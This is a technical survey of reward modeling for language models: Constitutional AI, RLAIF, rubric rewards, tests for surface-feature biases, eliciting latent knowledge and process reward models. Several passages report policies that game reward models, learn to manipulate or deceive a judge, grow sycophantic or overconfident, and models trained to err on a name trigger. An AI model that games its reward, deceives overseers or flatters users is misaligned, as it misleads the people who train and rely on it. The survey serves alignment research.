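A developer can also have experts write down what makes an answer good, instead of having them judge each answer. A language model then applies these instructions to as many outputs as the developer likes. If the model is too slow or costly to judge every rollout, a reward model can learn to predict its verdicts. Anthropic described an early version of this method in 2022. Since then, laboratories have changed the form of the instructions and the model that applies them.

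### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to turn down harmful requests and explain why, without collecting any human verdicts on harm. They wrote 16 short principles, one of which asks which answer a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give. In the first stage of training, the model criticized and rewrote its own answers to provocative prompts, then learned to imitate the rewrites. The second stage used reinforcement learning:

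1. The model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A feedback model reads both answers and one principle drawn at random, and assigns each answer a probability of being the better one.
3. A preference model, the paper's name for a reward model, learns to predict these probabilities.
4. The policy trains on the preference model's scores.

The third step is distillation. The feedback model is given a principle before it judges, but the preference model scores answers without one, so it has to learn an average over all 16. Suppose the feedback model gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being better under each of 12 principles and a 30 percent chance under each of the other four. The average is 67.5 percent, and the preference model can learn that figure without learning which principles answer B broke. However, Bai and colleagues found that drawing on all the principles made the preference model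 more robust than using the same one for every label.

The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The reinforcement learning runs used about 1.28 million prompts. If each prompt were used once, with one answer, the label ratio would be about 0.25, or 0.11 counting only the human comparisons.

With too much training, the policy over-optimized. It responded too harshly to people who asked harmful questions, or ended its replies with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

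Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human verdicts about harm, but the test conditions favored the assistant trained on AI labels. When Anthropic collected the human verdicts, it asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies. For the final tests, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, a standard that the earlier human verdicts did not reflect. A developer who relies on written principles can revise them and have a model relabel the data, without collecting new human verdicts.

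### Reasoning before judging

Bai and colleagues tested whether the feedback model judged more accurately if it reasoned first. On 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, reasoning made large models significantly more accurate, and averaging five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly further. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

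Better verdicts did not automatically make better training labels. After reasoning, the feedback model usually committed to one answer, with a probability close to 0 or 1. A reward model that trains on a probability p learns to separate the two answers' scores by:

$$r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 99 percent corresponds to a gap of 4.6, while a label of 60 percent corresponds to only 0.4. Policies trained on the confident labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 20 and 80 percent, and better still by limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent. Every confident verdict then became a mild preference, so the reward model learned which answer the reasoning favored but almost nothing about how strongly. The final policy was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than one trained without the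 reasoning.

### A distilled judge and a direct one

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether the preference model was needed, which Constitutional AI had not done. They used summaries of Reddit posts. In one run, a small language model compared pairs of summaries, a reward model of the same size learned from its choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores. In the other, the same small language model rated each new summary from 1 to 10, and the policy trained directly on those ratings. People then ranked the summaries from both runs against those of a baseline model trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

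| Source of reward | Preferred over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Reward model distilled from the small judge | 68% |
| Reward model distilled from a much larger judge | 71% |
| Reward model trained on human choices | 73% |
| Small judge rating every summary | 74% |

When people compared the two small-judge policies, they preferred the one trained on direct ratings 60 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggested that the direct method did better because it avoids the information lost in training a reward model to copy the judge, and because its judge doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes.

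The two runs also used different rating formats. In one, the judge compared two summaries, and in the other it rated one summary at a time. The small judge's comparisons matched people's choices only 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the larger judge. Small judges were also especially prone to favoring an answer because of its position. The researchers countered this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. But if a judge gives 80 percent to whichever summary comes first, the average is 50 percent and the label carries no information. A judge that rates one summary at a time can't have this bias, so some of the advantage may come from the rating format.

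Later work suggests that distillation need not cause the loss. Training on Ye and Benton's best reward models, which were refreshed during training, worked as well as training directly on the expert's scores. Policies can also over-optimize when the judge evaluates them directly. Kenton and colleagues' policies learned to manipulate a judge that evaluated every rollout.

The choice also depends on how much computing the judge requires. Lee and colleagues used the small model for direct ratings to save computing. Distillation makes a larger judge more practical, but in their experiment the larger judge's three-point advantage after distillation was not statistically significant.

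### Writing criteria once

A rubric gives the judge more specific instructions than a general principle does. Ye and Benton gave their graders rubrics that applied to a whole task, but here each prompt has its own list of criteria. HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, pairs 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. A language model checks answers against these criteria.

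Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal. If w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In this version, a judge model checks each criterion separately. In another, the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

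With rubrics, the expert's work grows with the number of prompts instead of rollouts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. At that rate, a run of 100,000 rollouts that used each prompt five times would need 1,250 rubrics. If each took an expert an hour, that would be less than half the time needed for the 3,000 verdicts in the first section's example. A rubric also doesn't describe the starting policy's answers, so it doesn't become outdated the way a reward model does.

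Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics from reference answers for their main datasets, which cover about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A separate experiment with HealthBench questions compared model-written rubrics with the clinicians' own criteria. The policy had 7 billion parameters, and the scores come from 1,000 held-out conversations.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
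|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by clinicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer produced most of the improvement over a bare rating, and breaking that answer into criteria added another four points. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpassed ratings with a reference answer, but the difference in its table is only 0.3 points. The clinicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer, even though clinicians also wrote the criteria for the test. On these questions, an expert who supplies a good answer may not need to write the criteria too.

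GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, judged the answers in both training and the main evaluations, so the policies may have learned to produce what that model scores highly as well as to meet the criteria. On a multiple-choice science test, which is a more independent check, training with rubrics beat training with ratings alone by up to 7 percent in relative terms, compared with 31 percent on HealthBench. *Rubricon* (2026), which trains on machine-written rubrics and tests on expert-written ones, also uses the same grader in training and testing.

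### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric records which features of an answer matter to the expert, in a form that other people can read and correct. It is worse at recording how they combine. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the paper's standard weights to two invented answers. The first recommends the full 780. The second recommends 150 and explains the danger, but skips the arithmetic.

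| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose, no arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | No | No |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
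| Reward | | 0.45 | 0.49 |

A doctor would reject the first answer, yet the two rewards are almost equal. This may be why the version with a single overall rating did best in the paper. A judge that reads the whole list can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. Changing the weights might not help much. In one test, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent.

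*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses criteria from physicians, not used in training, to study policies that exploit rubric rewards. In its method, the judge assesses a few broad dimensions of quality instead of many small items. The paper also includes a version that groups the original items and gives credit only if an answer meets every item in the group. If the three safety items above (the 150 units, the reason for a partial correction and the risk of overcorrection) were in one group, an answer recommending the full dose would earn nothing for that group, regardless of its arithmetic.

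Experts may also leave out criteria because they notice some faults only when they see them. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derives criteria from experts' margin comments on a text. For research proposals, the first rubric had five items, such as missing citations and overly broad research questions. Refining it added others, including whether the methods were feasible and fitted the research questions. In tests across six fields, refinement brought the rubrics closer to reference rubrics in four. Refinement mainly helped by covering more of the reference criteria, though in some fields it also added criteria that the reference did not contain.

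This matters more once a policy starts to optimize the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues included criteria for common mistakes, but removing them made no difference to the score. They suggest that models have trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make, and that this often takes human intuition and expertise. An expert who writes a rubric before training begins would face the same difficulty. Unless someone reads the policy's later answers and revises the rubric, it may not penalize a new trick.

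New prompts also need new rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write them for research questions. The main reward depends on whether the report that people preferred scores higher under the rubric. This distills human preferences into a model that writes criteria, which people can at least inspect, instead of one that scores answers directly.

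### Distilling the grader

A person or model still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write research reports, argues that concrete items leave less room for a judge's biases. Gunjal and colleagues found some support for this. They gave judge models of several sizes an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version of it. A rubric helped every judge pick the approved answer, and the smaller judges gained most. Policies trained under different judges scored 25.0 to 27.9 percent with rubrics and 22.0 to 25.4 percent without.

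If a small grader isn't reliable enough even with a rubric, it can learn from larger ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading commercial or research models apply the same rubric to sample answers, and uses the median credit for each criterion as the training target. For example, credits of 1, 1 and 0 give a target of 1. A smaller generative reward model is trained to reproduce these targets and then scores the policy's rollouts.

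Taking the median across teachers corrects a mistake made by one teacher but not one that most of them share. The student, like Liu and colleagues' less successful graders, is not rewarded for reasoning as its teachers did. But it has to match a verdict on every criterion, whereas those graders had to match only one score per answer, and this makes it harder for the student to reach the right total for the wrong reasons.

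### What the technical reports disclose

Two technical reports from Chinese laboratories describe reward models for large released systems. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, uses the model as its own critic for tasks such as creative writing. The model writes several answers and ranks them by comparing pairs against three kinds of rubric. The first sets out the assistant's core values, the second aims to prevent reward hacking, and staff write the third for particular instructions. For tasks without checkable answers, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its writing.

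| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Public and in-house preference data, plus staff-written rubrics | A "minimal set" of annotations |
| Number of judgments | Not given | Not given |
| Updates to the judge | Continual, using tasks with checkable answers | Reinforcement learning |
| Evidence that the judge helps | Assertion | Assertion |

Both systems appear to distill some human judgment into the critic. Kimi K2 learned to judge from preference data before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek probably used its annotations as targets when it trained the policy to judge, though it doesn't state this explicitly. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to find sentences with unsupported claims and used it as a reward model, but the report's description of this judge doesn't include the source of its labels.

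Both designs let the critic change with the policy, which should reduce staleness. But they also give the policy and its critic the same blind spots, and in Ye and Benton's experiments an untrained copy of the policy graded stories poorly. To address this, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on problems with checkable solutions, expecting better judgment there to carry over to subjective tasks. That is plausible for a factual essay but less obviously so for a poem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one study in which a mix of checkable and rubric rewards beat either kind alone, but that result doesn't show that a critic's skill transfers between tasks.

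On Moonshot's own test of open-ended questions in Chinese, Kimi K2 won about 60 to 65 percent of its comparisons with each of three rival models. Those rivals differed from it in size, data and every other part of training, so the result is weak evidence about the critic. A controlled test would train the same starting model twice, once with the self-critic and once with a reward model fitted to the same human judgments, and have people compare the answers. Bai and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2022, when they used the same prompts for all their reinforcement learning runs and published the number of comparisons behind each preference model.

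Laboratories also have more reason to describe methods they adopted than ones they tried and dropped. DeepSeek credits its generative reward model with "superior performance" but gives no results for a scalar alternative. Its decision to use a generative model shows that one major developer no longer considered scalar reward models worth using for these tasks. The reason could be accuracy, resistance to over-optimization, or the cost of human labels.

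## Tests for surface features in reward models

DeepSeek did not compare the accuracy of its generative and scalar reward models, and such a comparison would not have shown whether either kind responded to the annotators' reasons or only to surface features that correlate with them.

### A reward model that reads only polish

Suppose an untrained policy writes 500 polished mathematical proofs, with tidy notation and a confident conclusion, and 500 rough ones. An expert rejects a proof only if she finds a hidden error. She rejects 50 of the polished proofs and 450 of the rough ones, because the policy tends to write more cleanly when it can solve the problem.

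One reward model scores proofs only on polish, accepting every polished proof and rejecting every rough one. A second model checks the steps, and it catches 80 percent of the flawed proofs but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the sound ones. The first model matches the expert's verdict on 900 proofs and the second on 875, so a developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the first.

Training a policy against a reward model that scores polish makes every proof polished. This may help at first, if the policy writes more of the polished proofs it could already write. But presenting a flawed proof neatly earns the same reward as finding a sound one, and it is easier, so half of the policy's proofs could still contain errors after all of them are polished.

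| | Polished proofs | Flawed proofs | Polish reader agrees with expert | Step checker agrees with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 90% | 87.5% |
| After training | 100% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |

The polish reader now gives every proof the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing more. Before training, the only warning was in the 100 proofs whose polish and soundness did not match. The polish reader got all of them wrong, while the step checker got about 88 right. Such cases become rarer as the correlation between polish and soundness gets stronger, so researchers often create them by editing answers.

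### Reporting the truth or predicting the human

New verdicts from the expert would help detect a reward model that scores proofs by their polish, because she would reject half of the new proofs. They can't help detect one that has learned to predict what she will believe, including when she is wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, look for a training method that avoids this outcome.

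In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. The developer adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, but only for cases they can judge with confidence.

Two very different reporters fit those answers equally well. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

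| Case | Camera shows | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: clumsy theft | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Later: theft behind a fake image | Diamond | No | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator disagree only when the image fools people, so people can't supply a correct training answer for those cases. If people also mislabel 5 of 1,000 training cases in a predictable way, the simulator can match all 1,000 answers but the translator only 995, so training favors the simulator.

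The argument applies even more directly to a reward model, whose task is to predict the expert's verdict. A perfect human simulator would be a perfect distillation of the expert, and it would reward a policy for fooling her. Liu and colleagues' policies similarly learned to deceive an overseer whose blind spots the reward model had copied.

One reply is to strengthen the overseer, using AI helpers or debate to reveal hidden facts so that people can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues object that, even if these methods work as intended, training a network to make predictions may uncover facts more efficiently than any helper can explain them. For example, a network might predict how proteins fold using far fewer resources than a system that could also explain why. Better oversight would then let people judge more cases, but not all of them.

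Another reply is to penalize complexity, because the direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But the mapping may grow as the predictor gets larger and its concepts less familiar, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favoring the simulator. Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time harder to refute, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work, and they left that option open.

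The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the main types of solution among 197 contest proposals. One idea concerns a thief who puts a screen showing a false image in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch, the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the event has hardly changed. Training could therefore penalize abrupt switches. The center answered that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" greatly changes the meaning with little change in form, in which case an honest reporter would switch abruptly too.

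Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work however capable AI becomes, so these counterexamples only have to be possible. A developer working with current models may care more about how often the problem arises. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong. But the researchers trained these errors in deliberately, and a network that learned to predict human beliefs in ordinary training might store its knowledge differently.

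### Changing one feature at a time

Surface correlates are easier to test for than human simulation. In early research, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) found that length correlated with preference labels, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that preference models often scored agreement with the user above a correct answer. A correlation with length is hard to interpret because a longer answer may also contain more useful information, so newer tests change one feature and keep the substance fixed.

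*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any general effect of rewriting would cancel out. Three people also judged each pair.

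Four public reward models and three commercial language models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs. The reward models disagreed with people most often on jargon and vagueness (more than half the time) and least often on lists (about 15 percent of the time).

Training a reward model to ignore length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. The oldest model was no better than chance at picking the correct answer over the wrong one at normal length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. A test with only padded correct answers would have made the model look good at mathematics. Several newer models,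 whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, made the opposite mistake and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with this phrase. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, so a policy trained on their scores would learn to sound sure when it is wrong.

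To test whether a reward model favors answers that agree with the user, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
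| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would score 0 and 100 percent. DeBERTa's two figures are nearly equal, so the suggestion seems to have disrupted its judgment in general, not just biased it toward agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows the clearest bias toward agreement.

A single pair of answers can be unrepresentative. For each prompt, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead uses 64 answers that agree with a user's misconception and 64 that correct it, and compares their average scores under public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average on a significant share of prompts. A policy trained on those prompts would tend to learn to confirm the user's mistake.

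Other tests change the wording or format of both answers in ways that should not affect their ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including typos, paraphrases and extra quotation marks. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping these formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. Generative reward models were also brittle.

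Newer benchmarks cover more features. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for seven superficial qualities, including an air of authority, assertiveness and emotional tone. It also uses pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, as with the rough but sound proofs in the example above.

### Biases in the verdicts and biases added by copying

These tests show that a reward model responds to a feature, but not whether it learned to do so from the overseer. An earlier section wrote a reward model's score as the answer's true quality q plus the overseer's bias b. Distillation can add an error of its own, e:

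$$r(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e(y)$$

Suppose an expert scores confident answers 5 points too high, and a reward model trained on her scores rates them 12 points too high. If we edit an answer only to sound more confident, the reward model's score rises by 12 points. If the expert scores both versions, her score rises by 5, so 5 of the 12 points came from her and distillation added the other 7.

Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to this comparison, because they showed people the same edited pairs. They also examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The reward models' preference for lists on the edited pairs matched people's, so it appears to come from the annotators' choices. Annotators had chosen answers with jargon only 54.4 percent of the time, but on the edited pairs the reward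 models favored jargon much more than people did. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

Most of the difference between −0.12 and +0.36 probably arose in training the reward models, but the comparison can't prove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited new people to judge the edited pairs, and their tastes may have differed from those of the original annotators. People may also notice jargon more easily when it is the main difference between two answers.

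The degree of sycophancy depends on the kind of overseer. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models trained on preference data chose it at a similar rate. The commercial language models chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. If a developer used such a model as the overseer, even a reward model that copied its verdicts perfectly would probably inherit this bias.

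A reward model can favor sycophancy even when it is based on written principles that discourage it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of Gemma, an open language model that was given Anthropic's constitution for Claude as guidance. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. Because this reward model is a weighted list of criteria, a developer can see that weight and change it. Identical content received different ratings depending on whether users said they liked or disliked it, and penalizing sycophancy substantially narrowed that gap.

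In the proof example, the expert did not favor polish. Polish correlated with her approval because the policy tended to write sound proofs more neatly, so her verdicts on polished but flawed proofs would correct the reward model. If she did favor polish, the developer would have to change her verdicts or constrain the reward model.

### Right verdicts with unlike critiques

A generative reward model writes a critique, so researchers can compare the reasons in the critique with a person's. In one example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a reward model picks the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. Its critique describes both answers as factually correct and lists the structure of the chosen one as a strength. The human reviewer chose the same answer because the other one contained historical errors.

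The paper measures how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people wrote critiques to go with their preferences. A language model extracts the main points from the human critique and the reward model's critique and counts the matches. The similarity score is F1, the measure Elasky and colleagues used for judges. If the human makes two main points and the reward model makes three, one match leaves two false alarms and one miss, for a score of 0.4. Two matches give a score of 0.8. A critique that scores above 0.5 counts as sound.

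By this measure, 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 percent of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's. The paper gives the usual range as 20 to 30 percent, although two of these three figures exceed it. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. A model can guess correctly half the time when choosing between two answers, but is much less likely to guess a numerical answer correctly.

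A critique that differs from the human's may still be valid, because an answer can have more than one serious fault. The researchers checked their measure against 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. The measure matched 45 of the labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with a human one, but only 36 when Gemini had no human critique for comparison. The human critiques clearly helped, but with 4 errors in 49 cases, the measure can't give the share of flawed critiques to the nearest percentage point.

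The researchers then used similarity as part of the reward for training reward models. A wrong verdict received 0, and a correct verdict received 1, plus a bonus if its critique was sound. Wrong verdicts never received the bonus because their critiques were almost always flawed, and removing this rule made the results worse. Scoring critiques only by the share of human points they covered tended to cause reward hacking, probably because a reward model can cover more points by listing as many faults as possible.

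Most of the 164,000 training pairs had no human critique. Giving the bonus only to pairs with a human critique worked worse than giving no bonus at all. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict the bonus for the rest, and kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. Without updates, its predictions became less accurate during training.

Rewarding critiques raised the accuracy of a reward model with 7 billion parameters on all seven tests. The paper gives the new average as 64.8 percent, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4 percent. The version trained without critiques averaged 61.6 percent, so the gain is about 2 points instead of 3.

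The gain was larger when the researchers trained policies for 100 updates against each reward model. Four language models judged the policies' answers. On average, they preferred the policy trained with the critique-supervised reward model in 52.3 percent of comparisons and the other policy in 39.4 percent, and the rest were ties. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers, so the preference was not due to greater length. This supports Lai and colleagues' finding that reward models with similar accuracy can have very different effects on a policy. But 100 updates may be too few to reveal over-optimization, which took hundreds of updates to appear in some of Ye and Benton's runs.

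### What the remedies fixed

Counterfactual training pairs target features that the developer already suspects of biasing the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and RewardBench accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 3.8 points for sycophancy and 4.7 for lists.

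The design of the pairs helps explain the rises. The answer with the added feature always loses, so the reward model can reduce its loss by penalizing the feature everywhere. This penalty is a mistake for lists, which the reward model had favored about as much as people did. Adding the feature to the winning answer in an equal number of pairs would make the penalty less effective at reducing the loss.

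Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. The table shows the accuracy of this model and of one trained in the usual way, before and after the changes to wording and format.

| Category | Original text: standard training | Original text: paraphrase training | Altered text: standard training | Altered text: paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
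| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from altering the text shrank in every category, even though most alterations were not paraphrases. But the new reward model was less accurate on the original text. In the safety category, it was also less accurate on the altered text, so its drop was smaller only because it started lower. Still, when Wu and colleagues aligned language models with each reward model, outputs obtained with the new one won up to 59 percent of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one.

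Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal state without retraining it. They averaged the states for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. With h for the internal state and p for that direction, scaled to a length of one, the edited state is:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), the part of h along p is 7, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The rest of the reward model then gets no information from that direction. This method reduced the length and hedging biases. The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, and the hedging edit did not change it. The method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other harmful side effects. A user's opinion is sometimes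 good evidence, and the reward models apparently represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way.

A developer can find adversarial examples without a list of suspected features by searching for outputs that the reward model scores highly and the overseer rejects. The developer then adds these outputs to the training data. Some of the changes in reWordBench are adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of wrong code, but the benchmark uses them only to expose weaknesses. Wu and colleagues expect attacks designed for a particular reward model to do more damage.

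A policy in training does such a search automatically, and Ye and Benton used the results in their refits. The refitted reward models' success in training policies is stronger evidence than a better score on edited pairs, although refitting can't correct mistakes that the expert also makes.

### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

Removing the reward for one surface feature can lead a policy to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. They tried three penalty strengths, with four runs at each.

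| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

After the correction, the answers were shorter, as the researchers intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked. Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedges add words and that reward models tend to score them lower, so a policy trained to be brief tends to be rewarded on both counts for dropping them.

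Length is also linked to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than other replies. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs.

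Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such a substitution. They construct four starting policies for which every score on the test set is the same, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. After the same correction and training, one policy improves without a shift in any other bias, and another improves while a different bias shifts. The third gets worse because a different bias shifts, and the fourth gets worse without any such shift. The proof establishes that these outcomes are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

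A correction published by Huang and colleagues cut the average correlation between length and reward across a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But only the correlation within prompts affects a policy's advantages. When Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

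Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning. In five, the resulting policy's true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that the policy improved but didn't measure the other biases needed to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true quality. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting policies, or to select their best answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. A policy could still exploit a feature that nobody measured.

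## Process reward models trained on human step reviews

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. The process model learns from labels on individual steps. An expert who rejects a proof has usually found the step that fails, so she can provide such a label by marking it. A reward model that judges only polish will have trouble matching her labels, because a polished proof looks much the same before and after the error. When people provide the labels, training distills the judgment of a line-by-line reviewer into the process reward model.

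### Learning to mark steps

A person reads a solution one step at a time, usually one line per step, and labels each step. The process reward model takes the same solution as input and predicts each step's label at the end of that step. Lambert's code computes the loss only at those points.

Reviewers usually stop at the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, explain that it may be unclear what counts as correct after that, since a later step can follow logically from a false one. Let p be the model's probability that a step is correct, and let j be the number of the first wrong step. The loss is then:

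$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t<j} \ln p_t \; - \; \ln(1-p_j)$$

If the solution has no error, the last term disappears and the sum covers every step.

Suppose a shop takes 25 percent off an 80-dollar jacket, then adds 10 percent tax to the reduced price. The customer should pay 66 dollars, but the solution below gives 68.

| Step | Reviewer's label | Model's probability that the step is correct | Implied chance that the first error is here |
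|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The discount is 25% of 80, or 20 dollars | Correct | 0.98 | 2.0% |
| 2. The reduced price is 60 dollars | Correct | 0.97 | 2.9% |
| 3. The tax is 10% of 80, or 8 dollars | Incorrect | 0.30 | 66.5% |
| 4. The customer pays 68 dollars | None | 0.90 | 2.9% |
| No error anywhere | | | 25.7% |

The model gives the reviewer's finding a 66.5 percent chance, so the loss is 0.41. An outcome reward model would learn only that the solution is wrong, and would have to infer which of the four steps is wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this difference explains why step labels work well. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so another "incorrect" label on a whole solution adds little information.

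### Combining the step scores

To compare solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number, such as their product or their minimum. The product is the model's probability that every step is correct, which is 0.26 for the jacket solution. The minimum is the score of the weakest step, which is 0.30 for the same solution.

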